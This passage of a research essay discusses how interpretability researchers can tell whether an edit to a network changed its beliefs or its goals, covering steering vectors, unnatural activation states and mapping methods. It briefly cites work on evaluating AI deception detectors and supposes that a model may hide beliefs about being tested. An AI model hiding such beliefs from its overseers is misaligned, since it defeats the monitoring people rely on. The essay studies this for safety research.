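The researcher can do better by measuring the belief and the values separately, but she still has to divide the fall of 4.8 between them. If she counts the belief first, it takes the product from 6.4 to 3.2, which leaves a fall of only 1.6 for the values. If she counts the values first, they get the 3.2 and the belief gets the 1.6. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, because they turn a product into a sum:

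log(6.4/1.6) = log(0.8/0.4) + log(8/4)

Both terms on the right are log 2, so on this scale each change accounts for half of the fall.

That answer depends on how accurately she measures the belief. The table shows the value difference she would get by dividing 1.6 by the belief factor if her measurement of *p* were slightly wrong.

| Measured *p* after the edit | Belief factor | Inferred value difference | Share of the fall due to belief |
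|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 71 per cent |
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.4 | 4.0 | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 34 per cent |

An error of 0.05 in one probability is enough to make a balanced edit look like mainly a belief edit or mainly a goal edit.

She can catch some of these errors by measuring the values independently too. For example, she could test how many tokens the agent will give up to swap a blue gem for a red one, provided that the edit hasn't changed how much the agent values tokens. If this test gives a value difference of 4 and her belief measure gives a factor of 0.5, the product estimated from the agent's behaviour should be 2.0. It is 1.6, so either one of the measurements is wrong or the edit changed a third thing, such as how randomly the agent chooses.

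A researcher can often make a useful claim without an exact split. Suppose an edit lowers the belief factor from 0.8 to 0.4, and she knows only that the value difference, which was 8, is now between 7 and 8. The values account for the largest share of the change if the difference has fallen to 7. That share is log(8/7) divided by log(6.4/2.8), or 16 per cent. If her measure of the belief is right, at least 84 per cent of the change therefore came from the belief.

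The logarithmic split does not work when an edit makes either factor zero or reverses its sign, as the original belief edit did by changing *p* from 0.9 to 0.1. The researcher should then report both factors before and after the edit instead of shares.

### States the network never reaches by itself

In the cases so far, the agent has processed its altered belief or values in the usual way. But an edit to activations might put the network into a state that no input would produce, and the network's response to that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

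Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A network has four activations, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which feed three units:

unit 1 = 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5

unit 2 = *b* − 0.5

unit 3 = *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

Any unit with a negative total outputs zero instead. If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the network answers "A". Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1).

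The researchers then made a steering vector in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for class B from the average activation for class A. They added the resulting vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations for class B.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
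| B, first kind, plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector makes the network answer "A" in both cases, but for the first kind of B, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which never responds to a real input of either class. When Grant and colleagues moved the steered activations to the nearest point between the two natural A states, the network no longer answered "A".

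An abnormal state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third answer, "C", which depends partly on a number supplied by the context. Without steering, the network never answers "C" while that number is below 1. With steering, it does so as soon as the number passes 0.75. A researcher who tested the steered network only below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Offering gems on a table and asking about doors, the two tests, are themselves new contexts, so a steered agent could give a strange answer about the doors because of an effect like this one, and the researcher might mistake it for a new belief.

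Interventions often put a network into an unnatural state. If a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues tested three popular intervention methods on language models and found that all three moved activations further from their natural range than ordinary variation does. They stress that this alone does not make the results wrong. For instance, if the later layers don't respond to the unnatural part of a change, that part can't affect the network's behaviour.

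Grant and colleagues also had some success in keeping interventions closer to natural states. Researchers usually fit such interventions to make the network give the intended answer. In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues fitted them only to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. This cut a measure of the distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still worked over 99 per cent of the time. Interventions that stayed closer also tended to work better on classes they had not been fitted to. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance only lowers the risk of an unintended pathway.

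Makelov, Lange and colleagues raised a related worry in 2023, in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*. As Grant and colleagues describe it, patching can combine a direction that has no effect on behaviour with a dormant one, which would affect behaviour but stays the same across inputs. For example, suppose a network has two activations, *x* and *y*. The first, *x*, is 1 when red is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but nothing later in the network uses it. The agent's choice of door depends on *y*, which is always 0. A researcher patches along the diagonal between *x* and *y*, copying from a left case, (1, 0), into a right case, (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so *y* is now switched on and the agent changes doors. She concludes that the diagonal carries the agent's belief about the gem, although the agent has never used *x* to choose a door and *y* contains no information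 about the gem.

The interpretation is still disputed. Wu and colleagues published a reply to the argument in 2024, and one of them, Atticus Geiger, also co-wrote the original paper.

These examples cast more doubt on a researcher's claim to have found where the network keeps a belief than on her claim that an edit gave it a new one. If the edited agent answers questions, directs visitors and responds to evidence as though red were on the right, she has good evidence that it has the new belief, even if the edit didn't work through the network's usual pathway. But the edit is evidence of where the network keeps the belief only if it works through that pathway.

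### Mappings that fit any network

To find where a network stores a variable, researchers often start with a simple algorithm and look for its variables in the network's activations. For the gem agent, the algorithm might have one variable for the red gem's location, another for the gem the agent wants, and a rule that combines them to pick a door. The researchers learn a mapping from activations to variables. They then swap one variable's supposed content between two runs and check how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

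Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if researchers can make the mapping as complicated as they like, this method can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. They assumed mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can be set to produce any of the possible answers. Under these assumptions, a researcher could "find" a belief variable and a goal variable in a network that had merely memorised which door to open for each input.

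The experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, a model had to read a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and name the recipient. With a complicated enough mapping, an algorithm for this task fitted language models that could not do it, and it fitted untrained models with random weights perfectly. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, the match exceeded 80 per cent even for untrained networks.

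One reply is that such mappings have learned the task themselves, and that new material will expose them. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this, since the mapping no longer worked when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during fitting. Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate and stretch the activations but do little computation. In the same experiments, linear mappings fitted well only when the language model had learned the task, although they sometimes did better than the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that affects its behaviour and needs a non-linear mapping, so the restriction may exclude little that matters.

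Linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link unrelated features in a way that mimics the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The strictest mappings, which only rotate the activations, missed real variables in harder tasks, while looser mappings were more likely to produce false ones. A researcher who claims to have located a belief should therefore repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, because a "belief" that also appears there came from the mapping.

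A good match between a network and an algorithm also doesn't show that the network stores the belief and the goal in different places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the two can agree under every matching intervention without anyone knowing where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, each one needs its own block of coordinates, and changing the block must have the same effect as changing the variable. A network may have no such blocks for belief and goal.

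### Networks with no separate beliefs and goals

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often uses discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent can predict this and plan for it. But the program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks or a liking for them, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves. Someone who wanted to remove this "liking" would then have nothing specific to edit. They could make the program search less deeply, but this would change much else about its play.

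Smith and colleagues use the program to show that a pattern can be real and useful for prediction without a single mechanism behind it, though they do not think language models work quite like the program. If a model's beliefs and goals are patterns of this kind, every edit to the network may change both, because the same weights produce them.

They also give reasons specific to language models. One is that a model's beliefs seem to change easily with context. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, as though the prompt had changed its beliefs about itself. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. A researcher who finds a changed belief in one conversation may therefore not find it in the next.

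A chat model also has no clear distinction between acting and speaking. The gem agent reveals its values by what it takes and its beliefs by what it says. A chat model responds to both tests with text, so an edit that affected only how it talks about red gems could change both results. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act through tools, because their actions can contradict what they say.

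The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that researchers try to explain what happens inside networks in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. One aim is to keep a running log of a system's attitudes. The distinction between believing and wanting matters to him, as it does here, because a system that believes a disaster has happened and one that wants a disaster to happen may both represent the disaster, but only the second has a reason to bring it about.

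Researchers have found single directions for refusal and some other things, and there may be one for a belief that matters for safety, such as the belief that the model is being tested. They could use that direction without knowing whether every belief has one. But success with refusal is weak evidence about beliefs and goals in general, and a safety plan that depends on a simple direction will fail if none exists.

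Eronen takes a position between the two in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, arguing that beliefs and desires can be real causes of behaviour even if they are not particular brain states. On this view, the gem agent could have a belief about the red gem without storing it in any one place. A researcher could still change the belief and observe the effects, but she would have to identify the change by those effects rather than by where she made it.

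### When the tests find no change, or two changes

Suppose an edit changes an agent's behaviour, but test one shows the same ranking of outcomes as before and test two shows the same account of the world. The edit may have forced the action, damaged the agent, or made it care more about one state of the world than another, as the state-dependent edit did to the gem agent. The tests may also have been too insensitive to detect a change. Or the agent may not have separate beliefs and goals, in which case neither test measured what the researcher thought it did.

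If tests find no change in an agent's beliefs or goals after an edit, a researcher can check those tests on the unedited agent. First, she gives it ordinary evidence, such as a look behind the doors, and checks that its account of the world changes while its ranking of the gems stays the same. Then she starts again from the saved state, changes what the agent is trying to get, perhaps with a new instruction, and checks that its ranking changes while its account of the world stays the same. If both checks succeed, the tests can detect each kind of change separately, so finding neither after the edit suggests that the edit acted on a habit, an ability or the choice itself.

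If ordinary evidence and instructions always move both measures together, or move them differently each time she rewords the question, she should not describe the edit in terms of beliefs or goals. She can still report what the agent now does and in which situations.

If both tests find a change, the edit may have altered two states, or a single state that serves as both belief and goal, like the bee's inner representation of the nectar. To find out, she can try to undo one of the changes with evidence. If the edited gem agent sees where the gems are and corrects its account of their locations, but still takes the blue gem from the table, the edit changed two things that can change separately. If correcting the account always restores the old ranking, the agent may have only one state, or its new preference may have depended on the false belief.

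### How far researchers can separate them

Changes to beliefs and changes to goals are easiest to tell apart in a system built with labelled channels, such as the network that predicts where pedestrians are going, because researchers know which channel they edited. But that network's labels came from a simulator, and nobody has such labels for what a language model itself believes or wants.

Whether a small trained agent keeps its beliefs separate from its goals depends on its training. The maze network's training did not favour representing the position of the cheese separately from where to go, but training with both green and red walls would. Researchers could also control all of such an agent's inputs and run it thousands of times, so they could probably show fairly clearly which kind of edit they had made, though only for that agent.

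How well researchers can tell a belief edit from a goal edit in a language model depends on the belief or goal in question. They can make a reasonable case for a belief edit when the belief concerns a settled fact about the outside world, such as the right temperature for baking a cake. They can check the belief's consequences, set the model a task that depends on the belief, and see how the model responds to evidence. A goal edit is harder to establish, because a change in how the model ranks outcomes may come from a new belief about what the user wants. Edits to beliefs about the model's own situation are the hardest to establish, because the model may have a reason to hide those beliefs and current probes for them are unreliable. In most cases, researchers could at most support the claim that an edit worked mainly through a belief, or mainly through a goal, in the situations they tested.

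A study that claims either kind of edit should report at least the following:

- **The prediction.** Which kind of edit the researchers expected, and what they expected each test to find, written down before they ran the tests.
- **The evidence the agent had.** What the edited and unedited copies could read, and whether it was identical up to the moment of each test.
- **Both tests and the persistence check.** This includes the test that should show no change, with the largest change that the data leave open. For a belief edit, that means a limit on how far the ranking of outcomes could have moved.
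- **Checks on the tests themselves.** Whether ordinary evidence moved the belief measure alone in the unedited agent, and whether a new instruction moved the goal measure alone.
- **Control edits.** Results from a random vector of the same size, or from the same amount of training on neutral text.
- **How the changes add up.** The measured change in belief and in values, with margins of error, and whether together they account for the change in behaviour.
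- **Abnormal states.** For edits to activations, how far the edit moved them from their natural range, and whether the effect remained when the researchers moved them back towards it.
- **The mapping.** For any claim about where a belief or goal is stored, what kind of mapping the researchers allowed, and how well it did on new material and on an untrained network.
- **The contexts.** Where the result held and where it didn't, including at least one setting unlike those used to design the edit.

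Few researchers could do all of this for every edit. Those who report only the changed behaviour can still claim that the edit had an effect, but the claim should not use the words "belief" or "goal".
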